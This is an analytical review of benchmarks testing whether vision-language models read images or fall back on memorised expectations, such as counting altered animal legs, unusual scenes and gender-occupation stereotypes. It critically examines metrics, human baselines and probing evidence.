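| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2% | 93% | 18% |
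| Optical illusions | Shapes that really do differ | 24% | 76% | 48%, including unchanged illusions |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22% | 43% | 18% |

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two circles of equal size look unequal because of the circles around them. Vo and colleagues also tested models on altered illusions, such as an Ebbinghaus figure in which the two circles really are unequal. Four of the five models answered only 5–27% of the altered illusions correctly, apparently because they recognised the illusion and gave its well-known answer. The fifth, Claude Sonnet 3.7, answered 66% of the altered illusions correctly but only 43% of the originals.

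The published accuracy averages 17% over all seven domains, and 76% of the answers were the expected ones. These averages include the original illusions, for which the well-known answer is correct. Excluding those originals lowers accuracy to about 13% and raises the share of expected answers to about 80%.

The models did little better when the question needed no counting. They answered questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" correctly for every ordinary image but for only 25% of the altered ones. A general tendency to answer "yes" could explain this pattern, but not the counting errors.

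The errors were also consistent. When Vo and colleagues asked o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 each question five times, the models gave their most common answer 93% of the time on average. The two models rated their own confidence at 85% and 98%.

In the appendix, two newer models, GPT-5 and Grok-4, averaged 31% and 18% accuracy. More than half of GPT-5's lead over o4-mini, the best of the original five, came from the chess pieces. On animals, it was still right only 5% of the time. Grok-4 gave the expected answer less often than o4-mini (54% against 74%) but was no more accurate, because it mostly gave other wrong answers instead. Both models have identical published scores for game boards and patterned grids, which looks like a copying error, so their averages may be slightly off.

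### When the picture sets the expectation

The patterned grids test something different from the other six domains. Each grid has 6 to 12 cells on a side, and every cell contains either tally marks or dots like those on a die. The number of marks rises from one at the edge towards the centre, except in one cell that breaks the pattern. Vo and colleagues invented these grids, so no model could have learned from text how many marks a cell should contain.

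A model that gives the number the pattern predicts must therefore have got it from the rest of the picture. A text prior about the subject can't explain this error, and the error is hardly evidence that the model ignored the image. The model may not have inferred a pattern either. The number of marks depends on a cell's distance from the nearest edge, so many neighbouring cells have the same number. A model that read the wrong cell would therefore often give the "expected" answer by accident.

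The check on ordinary images also left out the grids, so we don't know how well the models count the marks in a cell that fits the pattern. The grid results are therefore best considered separately. In the five domains where the models had to count parts of familiar things, average accuracy was 9%, and 87% of the answers were stereotyped.

### Smaller counts and larger changes

Even in those five domains, some of the errors may come from weak counting. A Go board normally has 19 lines in each direction, and a model that can't reliably count to 20 may fall back on 19. Alzahrani and colleagues make this objection to VLMBias and point out that its edits are limited, often to a single extra leg.

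CounterCount is designed to avoid both problems. Each pair contains an ordinary picture and an altered version made from it by an image editor, and the researchers checked every pair by hand. The pairs cover 379 subjects in 17 categories, from birds and insects to flags, food and buildings. Most of the counts are small, and many of the changes are conspicuous, such as giving a giraffe five heads.

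The average accuracy of 49.5% on contradicting images is far higher than in VLMBias. The models still scored 46.8% when they had to supply the number themselves, so multiple-choice questions did not cause the improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score on the matching images, 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the contradicting ones right. Two smaller open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8 27B (62.1%), did better on the contradicting images.

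Accuracy varied widely by subject. Models were right about 82% of the altered buildings but only 20% of the altered insects and other crawling creatures. For those creatures, 73% of the models' answers were the usual number. The gap may arise because thin legs are harder to make out than chimneys, or because expectations are weaker for buildings, since a cottage with three chimneys is less strange than a spider with four legs. These results can't separate the two explanations.

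On the altered pictures, accuracy also fell as the number of parts grew, from 69% for two parts to 20% for seven or more. Accuracy on the ordinary pictures showed no such decline. We would expect this if the models recalled the usual number for ordinary pictures and had to count only when that number was wrong. A failure on a large count therefore remains ambiguous, even in this dataset.

Missing parts were harder for the models than extra ones. The models gave the usual number in 64–67% of cases when the editor had removed a part, and in 22–36% when it had added one. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that an absence is easier to overlook. Ordinary photographs may also contribute, because one of an animal's legs is often hidden behind another, so it is usually right to assume that a cat with three visible legs has a fourth.

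### How well do people do?

Vo and colleagues tested 78 people on the animals. Each person saw ten pictures, half of them altered, for a fixed time between 0.2 and 2 seconds. On the altered pictures, accuracy rose from 50% at 0.2 seconds to 70% at 0.5, 83% at 1 and 94% at 2 seconds. The share of stereotyped answers fell from 34% to 5% over the same range. So people also give the usual number when they see a picture only briefly, though far less often than the models did.

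The paper's conclusion gives human accuracy on the benchmark as about 45% to 96%, which doesn't quite match these figures. Describing this as accuracy on the whole benchmark is also too broad, because the participants only counted animals' legs. They might have needed much longer than two seconds to count the lines on a Go board or the pieces on a chessboard.

For every image in CounterCount, Alzahrani and colleagues collected 25 human answers and used the majority answer as a baseline. It was right for 98.9% of the matching images and 97.5% of the contradicting ones. A majority vote is more accurate than a typical voter. If each person were right 70% of the time and their errors were unrelated, a majority of 25 would still be right about 98% of the time. The individuals were probably much more accurate than 70%, since each had answered at least seven of eight questions correctly on a qualifying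 test. The result shows that the altered counts are visible and that most people agree on them.

### Counts, attributes and relations

Chen and colleagues divided the 300 pairs in CDH-Bench equally among unusual counts, unusual attributes and unusual relations. The attributes include colours, materials, temperatures and physical states, and the relations include mice hunting cats and houses standing upside down. The table gives each model's accuracy on the contradicting images, and the last three columns break down the multiple-choice score.

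| Model | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Attributes | Counts | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 82% | 84% | 79% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 76% | 74% | 76% | 75% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84% | 72% | 69% | 69% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 66% | 58% | 65% | 75% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76% | 65% | 69% | 47% | 78% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 77% | 65% | 54% | 71% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 59% | 58% | 48% | 71% |
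| GPT-5.4 mini | 64% | 53% | 53% | 43% | 64% |

On the matching images, the same models scored between 87% and 96% in both formats. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to reporting unusual things reliably. GPT-5.4 did only slightly better than its smaller version, and in both formats it did worst on the number of body parts, such as fingers.

Chen and colleagues conclude that unusual counts cause the most persistent drop in performance, but their figures support this only in part, because the hardest kind of anomaly depends on the measure. In the multiple-choice format, average accuracy on contradicting images was lowest for counts, at 62%, compared with 65% for attributes and 74% for relations. But the models also made more mistakes on ordinary counts, so the average contrast gap was larger for attributes (29 points) than for counts (26) or relations (22). With yes/no questions, relations had the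 largest gap, at 20 points, compared with about 15 for counts and about 14 for attributes.

Question format affected accuracy most for counts. Average accuracy on unusual counts was 79% with yes/no questions and 62% with four options, while accuracy on relations hardly changed. Chen and colleagues think that a list of options makes the stereotyped answer compete directly with the right one. A simpler explanation for part of the difference is that random guesses are right more often on yes/no questions.

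Some of the questions are also doubtful. One asks for the density of a piece of foam that is supposed to be "dense and heavy", although weight isn't visible in a picture. Another asks "What is unusual about the whale's environment?" That wording suggests to the model that something is odd, and it is misleading when paired with the matching picture of a whale in the ocean. Alzahrani and colleagues also complain that some images are ambiguous. A human baseline would show how much these problems matter, but the main results of CDH-Bench don't include one.

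### Do larger models make fewer of these errors?

A larger model might read pictures more accurately, but it can also store more facts about what is usual. Chen and colleagues examined the effect of model size in two series of Qwen3-VL models. The Instruct models answer directly, while the Thinking models write out their reasoning first. The figures combine both question formats.

| Parameters | Instruct: accuracy on contradicting images | Instruct: contrast gap | Thinking: accuracy on contradicting images | Thinking: contrast gap |
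|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 36% | 45 points | 53% | 39 points |
| 4 billion | 43% | 47 points | 51% | 43 points |
| 8 billion | 44% | 50 points | 52% | 43 points |
| 32 billion | 51% | 42 points | 58% | 36 points |

The Thinking models did better than the Instruct models at every size, and the smallest Thinking model slightly outscored the largest Instruct model. The Instruct models improved steadily with size, while the Thinking models improved only at 32 billion parameters. Between 2 and 8 billion parameters, the Instruct models became more accurate on both contradicting and matching images, but their contrast gap grew because accuracy rose faster on matching images, from 81% to 94%.

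Reasoning reduced the number of errors more reliably than it changed the share that matched the stereotype. On multiple-choice questions about images that contradicted the stereotype, 89% of the 8-billion-parameter Thinking model's errors matched the stereotype, compared with 79% for the Instruct model of the same size.

The effect of model size differs across other tests. Vo and colleagues compared two pairs of open models and found that the larger model in each pair gave stereotyped answers more often. The share rose from 59% for Pixtral 12B to 72% for Pixtral Large, and from 53% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to 68% for the 72-billion-parameter version. Accuracy changed by less than three points in both pairs. The researchers suggest that larger models are more biased because they know more. In CounterCount, however, larger models were more accurate and less biased in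 every open model family except Gemma 3.

Both results could be right. A small model that doesn't recognise a flag can't recall how many stars the flag should have, so its errors will be more scattered. A larger model will recognise the flag, but it will do better only if it can also count the stars. Counting is easier in CounterCount because the numbers are smaller and the changes are clearer.

### When the prompt states the usual fact

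Sun and colleagues made the test harder by mentioning the stereotype in the prompt. PriVE-Bench covers five domains: missing object parts, unusual counts, altered fashion logos and patterns, altered everyday objects, and the composite brain scans. Each domain has equal weight in the average.

GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the original images to 46.7% on the contradicting ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. The six open models, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families, scored 61–84% on the originals and 28–40% on the contradicting images. Models gave stereotyped answers most often for unusual counts (78% on average), followed by fashion items (68%).

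Some of these errors may occur because the models defer to the prompt, rather than because of a text prior. CounterCount's questions don't state the usual number, and the models gave the stereotyped answer for only 39% of the images that contradict it. The images and most of the models differ, so the comparison suggests but doesn't prove that the prompt has an effect.

The eight models also averaged only about 75% on the original images, where the question should be easy because the picture agrees with what the prompt says is usual. The brain scans account for part of the shortfall, but accuracy in the other four domains still works out at about 80%. Whatever causes these errors will also cause some of the errors on the contradicting images, so GPT-5's 46.7% isn't simply the share of cases in which it resisted the stereotype.

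### Floating pianos and burning ice

Lin and colleagues' ContraSense benchmark, from November 2026, tests models on whole scenes, including objects in the wrong surroundings, objects of impossible sizes, a floating piano and a burning ice cube. The newest model they tested is GPT-4.1, from 2025.

| Model | Separate ordinary images | Contradicting images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 92% | 54% |
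| GPT-4o | 85% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 82% | 38% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 79% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-VL 7B | 81% | 36% |

People scored 96% on the contradicting images, far above the models. The scoring is strict, since an image counts only if all six answers about it are right. If GPT-4.1's errors were independent and spread evenly over the questions, a score of 60% would mean that it answered about 92% of the individual questions correctly. By the same calculation, people answered more than 99% correctly. The gap would then be about 7 percentage points per question, compared with 36 per image.

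The two columns don't come from matched pairs. Lin and colleagues generated the ordinary images separately, from new descriptions of ordinary scenes, so the two sets may differ in much more than whether they violate an expectation. The sixth question also changes, from asking for the most striking oddity in the contradicting images to asking what an object is for in the ordinary ones. Models answered more than 95% of these replacement questions correctly even when they received only noise instead of the picture. The easier question raises the score on the ordinary images, so the drops of 26 to 45 points probably overstate the effect of the unusual scenes.

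Comparing kinds of scene is more informative, since it uses only contradicting images and the same types of question. GPT-4.1 scored about 62% on objects in the wrong surroundings, impossible sizes and violations of physics, but 45% when an object's function or state was wrong, as with the burning ice. That category was also the hardest for five of the other seven models. Perhaps it is easier to report that a boat is in a bathroom than that something recognisable as ice is on fire, since the first requires only naming two familiar things.

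### The same model on different tests

Several models appear in more than one of these tests, which helps separate the effect of the model from the effect of the test. The figures are accuracies on contradicting images, except for the VLMBias averages, which also include the unchanged illusions.

| Model | VLMBias | PriVE-Bench | CDH-Bench | ContraSense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14% | – | – | 60% |
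| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 17% | – | – | 54% |
| GPT-5 | 31% | 47% | – | – |
| Qwen3-VL 8B Instruct | – | 32% | 44% | – |
| Qwen3-VL 32B Instruct | – | 40% | 51% | – |

GPT-4.1 scored about four times as high on ContraSense as on VLMBias, even though ContraSense requires six correct answers for each image. The most likely reason is the property each benchmark tests. The model's age can't be the reason, because both scores come from the same model. A model can report a boat in a bathroom without examining either closely. To notice a dog's fifth leg, it has to tell apart several similar parts and count them exactly, while everything else in the picture still fits an ordinary dog.

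Target size adds to this, since VLMBias includes tiny car badges and ContraSense leaves out such small details. When Vo and colleagues tripled the width and height of the whole image, average accuracy rose only from 15% to 18%. The badge had more pixels but still took up the same small share of the image.

The general difficulty of the questions may be another factor, since PriVE-Bench seems harder than CDH-Bench for the two Qwen3-VL models on both kinds of image. Both models scored 11 or 12 points lower on the contradicting images in PriVE-Bench and 9 to 12 points lower on the matching images. Their contrast gaps were therefore almost the same in the two tests, at about 50 points for the smaller model and 42 or 43 for the larger one. Such close agreement may be partly a coincidence, since the prompts that state the usual fact could have raised scores on one kind of image and lowered them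 on the other.

Naming the subject in the question appears to matter less. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced words such as "parrot" with "animal" throughout CounterCount, and average accuracy hardly changed. Adding names also had a small effect in VLMBias.

Newer models do better on some of these tests, but not consistently. Gemini 3.1 Pro was well ahead of the older Gemini 2.5 Flash on CDH-Bench, and GPT-5 was ahead of o3 and o4-mini on VLMBias. Yet GPT-5.4 did worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, got more than half of CounterCount's altered counts wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, from July 2026, are the newest commercial models in any of the five tests, and Alzahrani and colleagues ran both with reasoning switched off. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how the leading models of late 2026 perform when they reason before answering.

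## What does the comparison show when the stereotype is about people?

Suppose we show a model two pictures of the same hospital corridor, one with a man and one with a woman, both in scrubs. We ask whether the person is a doctor or a nurse, and the model answers "doctor" for the man and "nurse" for the woman. Its answer changed with the image, so it used the image. It also treated the two people unequally, because neither picture shows which job the person has. Another model might ignore both pictures and answer "doctor" each time, which would look like equal treatment.

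In the banana and extra-leg examples, a model that follows the image more closely is right more often. When the pictures show people, visual reliance is separate from social bias, which is an unjustified difference in how a model treats groups. The same pair of pictures can test either one, depending on the question. The answer to "Is this a man or a woman?" should differ between the two pictures, while the answer to "Is this a doctor or a nurse?" should be the same.

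Even when the picture does settle the answer, the two properties need different sums. Suppose a model has to choose "his" or "her" for equal numbers of men and women. Then:

error gap = errors on men − errors on women

difference between pictures = 100% − errors on men − errors on women

The second calculation is the share of men who get "his" minus the share of women who do, as in the 2022 gender test. The models in this table are imaginary.

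| Model | Errors on men | Errors on women | Error gap | Difference between pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reads the picture correctly | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Always answers "his" | 0% | 100% | −100 | 0 |
| Uses the picture but leans towards "his" | 0% | 30% | −30 | 70 |

The first two models treat men and women equally, but only one of them looks.

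### An early test of associations

Two years before Malik and Johansson presented their test, *Measuring Social Biases in Grounded Vision and Language Embeddings* (Ross, Katz and Barbu, 2020) compared images that support a social stereotype with images that counter it. Ross and colleagues examined embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model, without asking the models any questions. In a vision-language model, the embedding of "lawyer" can change with the picture that accompanies the word.

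The tests measure how much closer a word *w* is to one set of embeddings, *A*, than to another, *B*:

*s*(*w*, *A*, *B*) = average similarity of *w* to *A* − average similarity of *w* to *B*

If *w* is "man", *A* is "lawyer" and *B* is "teacher", a positive result means the model associates men more with law than with teaching. Ross and colleagues collected 10,228 images, mostly from Google, because two standard collections of captioned photographs were too skewed to supply examples for most of their tests.

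Their first test asks whether "man" and "woman" have different associations when all the pictures count. The second pairs "man" only with pictures of male lawyers and teachers, and "woman" only with pictures of female ones, to see whether the bias survives clear evidence that women do both jobs. The third measures how much the choice of pictures matters. For a single pair of words, it is:

image effect = ½ × ( |*s*(man, *A*ₘ, *B*ₘ) − *s*(man, *A*𝓌, *B*𝓌)| + |*s*(woman, *A*𝓌, *B*𝓌) − *s*(woman, *A*ₘ, *B*ₘ)| )

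*A*ₘ is "lawyer" shown with pictures of male lawyers, *A*𝓌 is the same word shown with pictures of female lawyers, and *B* works the same way for teachers. Suppose "man" scores 0.30 with the male pictures and 0.28 with the female ones, and "woman" scores −0.10 with the female pictures and −0.14 with the male ones. The image effect is only 0.03, although "man" and "woman" remain about 0.4 apart.

The results for VisualBERT and ViLBERT, a similar model from 2019, mostly followed this pattern. For gender and occupation, the bias in the first test was about 0.9 to 1.1 standard deviations for VisualBERT and 1.6 to 1.8 for ViLBERT. Using only pictures that countered the stereotype left both ranges almost unchanged. Ross and colleagues concluded that language dominates the embeddings and that visual evidence against a bias mostly does not remove it.

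That conclusion didn't hold for images from a collection that ViLBERT had trained on. There, the third test gave effects of 1.8 to 1.9 for gender and occupation, so the pictures mattered a great deal. Some of the published results for this test are also negative, which should be impossible because the formula uses absolute values. Ross and colleagues also point out that a small image effect on bias doesn't mean the model ignores images in general.

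### Why a photograph can't show only a group

A text-only test can name a group and an attribute separately, as in "My sister is caring" and "My sister is rude". A photograph of someone's sister also shows her expression and posture, and a photograph of rudeness shows a person who looks male or female. Zhou, Lai and Jiang (2022) therefore stopped trying to separate the two in *VLStereoSet* and used pictures of whole situations. For a picture of a rude sister, the model chooses among "My sister is caring", "My sister is rude" and the meaningless "My sister is hi".

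The dataset has 1,028 images covering gender, profession, race and religion, half matching the stereotype and half contradicting it. On the contradicting half, the share of images for which a model chose the stereotyped caption ranged from 29% (FLAVA) to 46% (CLIP, a model trained to match web images with their captions). Zhou and colleagues compare these rates with the 33% expected from random choice and conclude that most of the six models show stereotypical bias.

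Random choice is a misleading baseline, though, because it picks the meaningless caption a third of the time, whereas CLIP did so for only 12% of all images. A model that ruled out the meaningless caption and chose randomly between the other two would pick the stereotyped one 50% of the time. If each model chose the meaningless caption equally often on both halves, CLIP picked the stereotyped caption in 52% of its meaningful choices, ALBEF, the best of the six, in 38%, and the other four in 46–50%. For most of these models, the results look more like an inability to tell from the picture which caption was right than a strong preference for stereotypes.

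Zhou and colleagues also tried to find out whether a stereotyped choice came from the words or from the picture. They replaced "sister" with "sibling", and then replaced the picture with a white one:

text part = ln [*P*(stereotyped caption | picture) / *P*(neutral-worded caption | picture)]

image part = ln [*P*(neutral-worded caption | picture) / *P*(neutral-worded caption | white picture)]

For CLIP and ALBEF, both parts were positive in most of the gender cases. A positive image part means that the image of the woman made the model more likely to choose "caring", so the image contributed to the stereotyped choice. But the analysis included only cases where the model had already chosen the stereotyped caption. This selects for high initial probabilities, so chance alone would make some of these scores positive.

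### The same scene with a different person

The hospital corridor is based on one of 50 scenes in PAIRS, a dataset that Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) introduced in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*. Each scene has four AI-generated versions, which are as alike as possible except that one shows a Black man, one a Black woman, one a white man and one a white woman. In 20 of the scenes, the person could have either of two jobs. Another 20 show everyday activities, and 10 show actions that could be innocent or criminal, such as opening a window.

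Fraser and Kiritchenko count two kinds of behaviour as unbiased. A model may decline to choose, or it may choose based on something else in the scene, as long as it gives the same answers for all four people. None of the four open models they tested in 2023 did either consistently for jobs. All four gave the male-dominated job to men more often than to women, and the differences were statistically significant. Three of the four rated white people as higher in status, and the difference was statistically significant for two of them.

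The models' answers to direct questions about crime showed no significant racial difference. But when the models described or wrote stories about a person in an orange prison jumpsuit, all four associated the Black man, but not the white woman, with crime, so their responses evidently depended on who was in the picture.

Parallel images matter because ordinary photographs of men and women differ in much more than the people. For *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to guess gender from a list of the objects in a photograph. It was right 71–81% of the time across four widely used datasets. A model that judges the men and women in such photographs differently may therefore be reacting to objects, such as a tennis racket. When Hirota and colleagues blacked out some of the objects in one dataset, Qwen2-VL went from the least biased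 of the models tested to the second most biased. Some of the bias scores were already small, which makes rankings unstable, but the result also shows that a model can rely heavily on an image without relying on the person in it.

### Pronouns and occupations

Unlike PAIRS, *VisoGender* (Hall and colleagues, 2023) uses images that show which answer is correct, at least if we accept the label for the person's apparent gender. Its 690 images cover 23 occupations. Some show one person with an object, for a caption such as "the doctor and her stethoscope", and others show two people, as in "the doctor and his patient".

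Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) used these images to test six newer open models in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*. They gave each model the picture and the words "The doctor and", then checked whether "his" or "her" was more probable as the next word. With two people in the picture, MiniCPM-o 2.6's error rate was 45 points higher for women than for men, while Phi-3.5-vision's was 36 points higher for men. The other four models had gaps of less than 10 points. When the models captioned everyday photographs, no gap exceeded 2 points, so a model's bias score on one task is a poor predictor of its bias on another.

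The main experiment put solved examples in the prompt, either all about men or all about women. Qwen-VL got the pronoun wrong for 85.5% of the women in the two-person pictures after eight examples about men, but for only 9.7% of the women in the same pictures after eight examples about women.

If a model is wrong about 85.5% of the women, the difference between pictures of men and women can be at most 14.5 points, even if it is right about every man. So after the male examples, Qwen-VL was mostly continuing the pattern in the prompt rather than using the image. It acquired this preference from the prompt, not from training, but the preference displaces the image in the same way as a text prior. Xiang and colleagues found no such effect when the models answered general questions about photographs, where the answers seldom depend on gendered words.

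### When the picture doesn't show gender

For *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji generated images of faceless or obscured workers in 15 occupations. A person checked each image and discarded any with visible signs of gender. Like the uncoloured apple drawings that Nemitz and colleagues used, these images show what the question is about but not the answer.

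Marin-Llobet and colleagues report that the four open models they tested usually stated a person's gender accurately when it was plain. When gender was hidden and the models only had to describe what the person was doing, three of the four almost always used neutral words such as "person". The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes mentioned a gender, usually male. The results changed when the question was "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?"

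| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | "Male" answers, lowest to highest of four models |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% |
| Pilot | 7% | 58–88% |
| Waiter | 70% | 98–100% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33–58% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88–97% |
| Babysitter | 93% | 72–97% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12–40% |

Averaged over the four models, the answer was "male" for 95% of the pictures in the five occupations where women hold fewer than 30% of jobs, and for 65% in the seven where they hold more than 70%. The models therefore tend to answer "male" in general, which De Vassimon Manela and colleagues call skew, and do so less often for jobs held mostly by women, which they call stereotype. For hairdressers, "male" isn't even a sensible guess from employment statistics, because most hairdressers are women.

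The pictures contained no information about gender, so these results show the models' default rather than a failure to notice something in the image. The source of this default is less clear than it is for bananas. Marin-Llobet and colleagues compared the models' internal activity with gendered words. For florists and hairdressers, the activity was closer to female words in the middle of the network, but this lean faded or reversed before the answer. When they gave a model the names of female-dominated jobs without pictures, the female association instead grew stronger towards the end of the network. So the male default isn't simply a text prior attached to the job title.

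Visual details could still shift these associations. Changing a nurse's scrubs from blue to pink more than doubled the internal female signal, and a pink hat roughly halved the male signal for construction workers. Here, too, the model used the image to draw on a stereotype. One weakness is that the generated figures may have a subtly male build that the checker missed. A smaller test with real photographs of nurses and construction workers gave very similar answers, which makes this explanation less likely.

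### Fairer without the picture

Narnaware, Vayani and colleagues' *BBQ-V* (2025) has 14,144 questions about real photographs and rewards models for not guessing. One question is which of two people who were late for a board meeting was the chair. The only safe answer is that the picture doesn't show this. A second AI model grades each response for fairness, stereotyped reasoning, awareness that evidence is missing, and other qualities. Average scores for 19 models ranged from 43% for Llama 3.2 Vision 11B to 81% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

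For four models, Narnaware and colleagues also removed the pictures.

| Model | Score with the picture | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 74% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 66% | 81% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63% | 80% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 43% | 63% |

Every model scored 15 to 19 points higher without the picture. The researchers had replaced words such as "man" and "woman" in the text with references to the people in the image, so without it the models had no groups to stereotype and tended to decline to answer. Narnaware and colleagues take the difference as a sign of how important the visual context is. It does show that the pictures affected the answers, but it also means that a model could raise its score by ignoring them, so the ranking can't be used to compare how much models rely on the pictures.

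The models answered correctly when the text supplied the missing fact, so they don't refuse every question about people. But a model could get that fact from the text without using the image.

### What this does to a score for visual reliance

When a question has no right answer, we can't calculate accuracy, a contrast gap or a bias rate. We can still measure how much the answers differ between pictures, but that difference depends on both how much the model uses the image and how biased it is. In PAIRS, an unbiased model that interprets every picture correctly would score zero, and so would a model that ignores the pictures. A second question about the same pictures, such as what colour the scrubs are, would distinguish the two models.

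Labels based on appearance cause a different error. Fraser and Kiritchenko stress that nobody can reliably identify a person's gender or race from looks alone. This matters less for a test of visual reliance, which needs only what the picture appears to show, than for a system that classifies real people. Still, if 5% of the labels in each group disagree with what viewers see, a model whose answers match the viewers' will be marked wrong on 5% of each group, and its measured difference between pictures will fall from 100 to 90 percentage points. Choosing only clear-cut cases avoids this but makes the visual evidence so strong that it may hide a prior, as with a completely blue apple. The choice of words also limits the test. Xiang and colleagues compared only "his" with "her", so a model more likely to produce "their" was still counted as choosing one of the two.

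Refusals can make a model look less biased, or less dependent on the picture, than it is when it answers. Fraser and Kiritchenko scored each male-dominated job as 1, each female-dominated job as −1 and each refusal as 0. If a model always says "doctor" for men and "nurse" for women, its average scores for men and women differ by 2. If it refuses 40% of the questions and otherwise answers as before, the difference drops to 1.2. This is a practical problem because miniGPT-4 refused about 40% of the questions about status, while InstructBLIP refused almost none.

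Counting neutral answers as correct causes the opposite problem. Xiang and colleagues did this for captions, so a model that always wrote "person" would have no errors on either group. The formula at the start of this section would then give a difference of 100, although the captions contain no evidence that the model used the person's appearance. The researchers therefore also reported how often each model mentioned gender, and repeated part of their analysis using only the captions that mentioned it. Forcing a choice removes refusals, but it can also produce a bias that the same model's ordinary descriptions don't contain, as happened with the faceless workers.

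## Does a stereotyped answer mean the model failed to see?

Suppose someone shows a model a picture of a dog with five legs and asks how many legs it has. The model answers "four". There are at least three possible explanations:

- Missing detail: the image encoder passed on nothing that distinguishes this dog from one with four legs.
- Outweighed detail: the encoder passed on the fifth leg, but the text prior counted for more when the model chose its answer.
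- Misunderstood question: the model answered a question about dogs in general, or avoided an answer that contradicts common sense.

Of the three explanations, only a missing detail is a failure to see in the everyday sense, and only it calls for a better image encoder. Comparing the model's answers for the two pictures can't tell us which explanation is right, because all three predict a correct answer for an ordinary dog and "four" for the altered one. They therefore predict the same contrast gap and bias rate.

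The type of error doesn't settle the question either. Alzahrani and colleagues argue that a model that counts poorly would give a spread of wrong numbers, whereas 77% of the errors in CounterCount were the usual number. This is good evidence against random miscounting. But a model that can't make out the fifth leg would also guess four, as with the tiny car badges in VLMBias. The explanations can also combine, since even a moderate prior can outweigh the weak evidence from a faint fifth leg.

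### Asking easier questions first

One approach is to check what a model can do before testing it on the conflict. For *VLind-Bench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) built four tests for each of 302 situations, such as the Statue of Liberty holding a sword instead of a torch.

| Test | What the model receives | Statement that is true | Statement that is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The ordinary statue and an instruction to use common sense | The statue is holding a torch | The statue is holding a sword |
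| Perception | The statue with a sword | There is a Statue of Liberty | There is an umbrella |
| Common-sense bias | The statue with a sword, and a sentence saying that it holds one | The statue is holding a sword | The statue is holding a torch |
| Conflict | The statue with a sword, without the sentence | The statue is holding a sword | The statue is holding a torch |

A model passes a test only if it judges both statements correctly, so it can't pass by always answering "true". The final score covers only situations where the model passed the first three tests. If the model then fails the fourth, Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to the text prior.

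LLaVA-1.5 13B and InstructBLIP 7B both passed the conflict test about 21% of the time, but after the earlier failures were set aside, LLaVA scored 42% and InstructBLIP 15%. GPT-4o, the best model, scored 90%. The LLaVA and InstructBLIP scores come from few situations, and the two sets differ. LLaVA can have reached the last test in at most 74 of the 302 situations, and InstructBLIP in at most 50.

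The perception test covers the statue but not the sword. A model that recognised the statue without encoding the sword would pass the first three tests, because the third includes a sentence about the sword. It would fail the fourth, and Lee and colleagues would attribute the failure to the text prior rather than to the missing detail.

The common-sense test is more useful because it shows that some models resist odd statements even when they don't need the picture. LLaVA-NeXT 72B failed it in 24% of the situations where it had the relevant knowledge, even though the prompt stated the answer and told it to forget common sense.

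Misunderstanding the question seems to explain only a small part of the counting errors. When Vo and colleagues told models to answer only from what was visible, average accuracy on VLMBias rose from 17% to 19%. Alzahrani and colleagues warned models that some images had unrealistic counts and told them to count only what they saw, and accuracy on the altered images rose from 49.5% to 53.8%. If the models had taken the question to be about typical animals, these instructions should have helped much more.

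### Reading the leg count from inside a model

Vo and colleagues tested for a missing detail directly, using a linear probe. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal numbers while leaving the model itself unchanged. In this case, the encoder's output for each picture came to 1,152 numbers, and the probe calculated a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₁₅₂*x*₁₁₅₂ + *b*

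The *x* values come from the encoder, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The probe outputs "five legs" if the score is above zero and "four legs" otherwise.

The researchers trained the probe on 5,598 pictures of mammals and tested it on 696 others. The model was a small version of LLaVA-OneVision, with a language model of 0.5 billion parameters. They also trained probes at two later points in the model, and repeated the experiment with plain drawings of four or five rectangles. Random guessing would score 50%.

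| Source of the answer | Four or five legs | Four or five rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder's output | 95.26% | 99.42% |
| Probe after the connecting network | 91.24% | 98.41% |
| Probe on the last layer of the language model | 89.08% | 100% |
| The model's own answer | 49.71% | 65.52% |

The model answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals. Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and that the language model overrides that information with memorised knowledge.

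The probe's success proves that the encoder's output differs between the two groups of pictures in a way that a weighted sum can detect, but the difference may not be the number of legs. The researchers made the five-legged animals by editing pictures of four-legged ones, so the probe may have learned to recognise traces of editing. Editing the four-legged pictures too, without changing the number of legs, would test this. The probe was also trained on thousands of labelled examples of this one choice, so its success doesn't mean that the model could have used the same information.

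The model had no reason to expect four rectangles rather than five, yet it got only 66% right, even though a probe on its last layer was always right. Much of its difficulty therefore seems to lie in turning encoded information into a number. A model can fail to use a detail it has encoded even when no text prior outweighs that detail.

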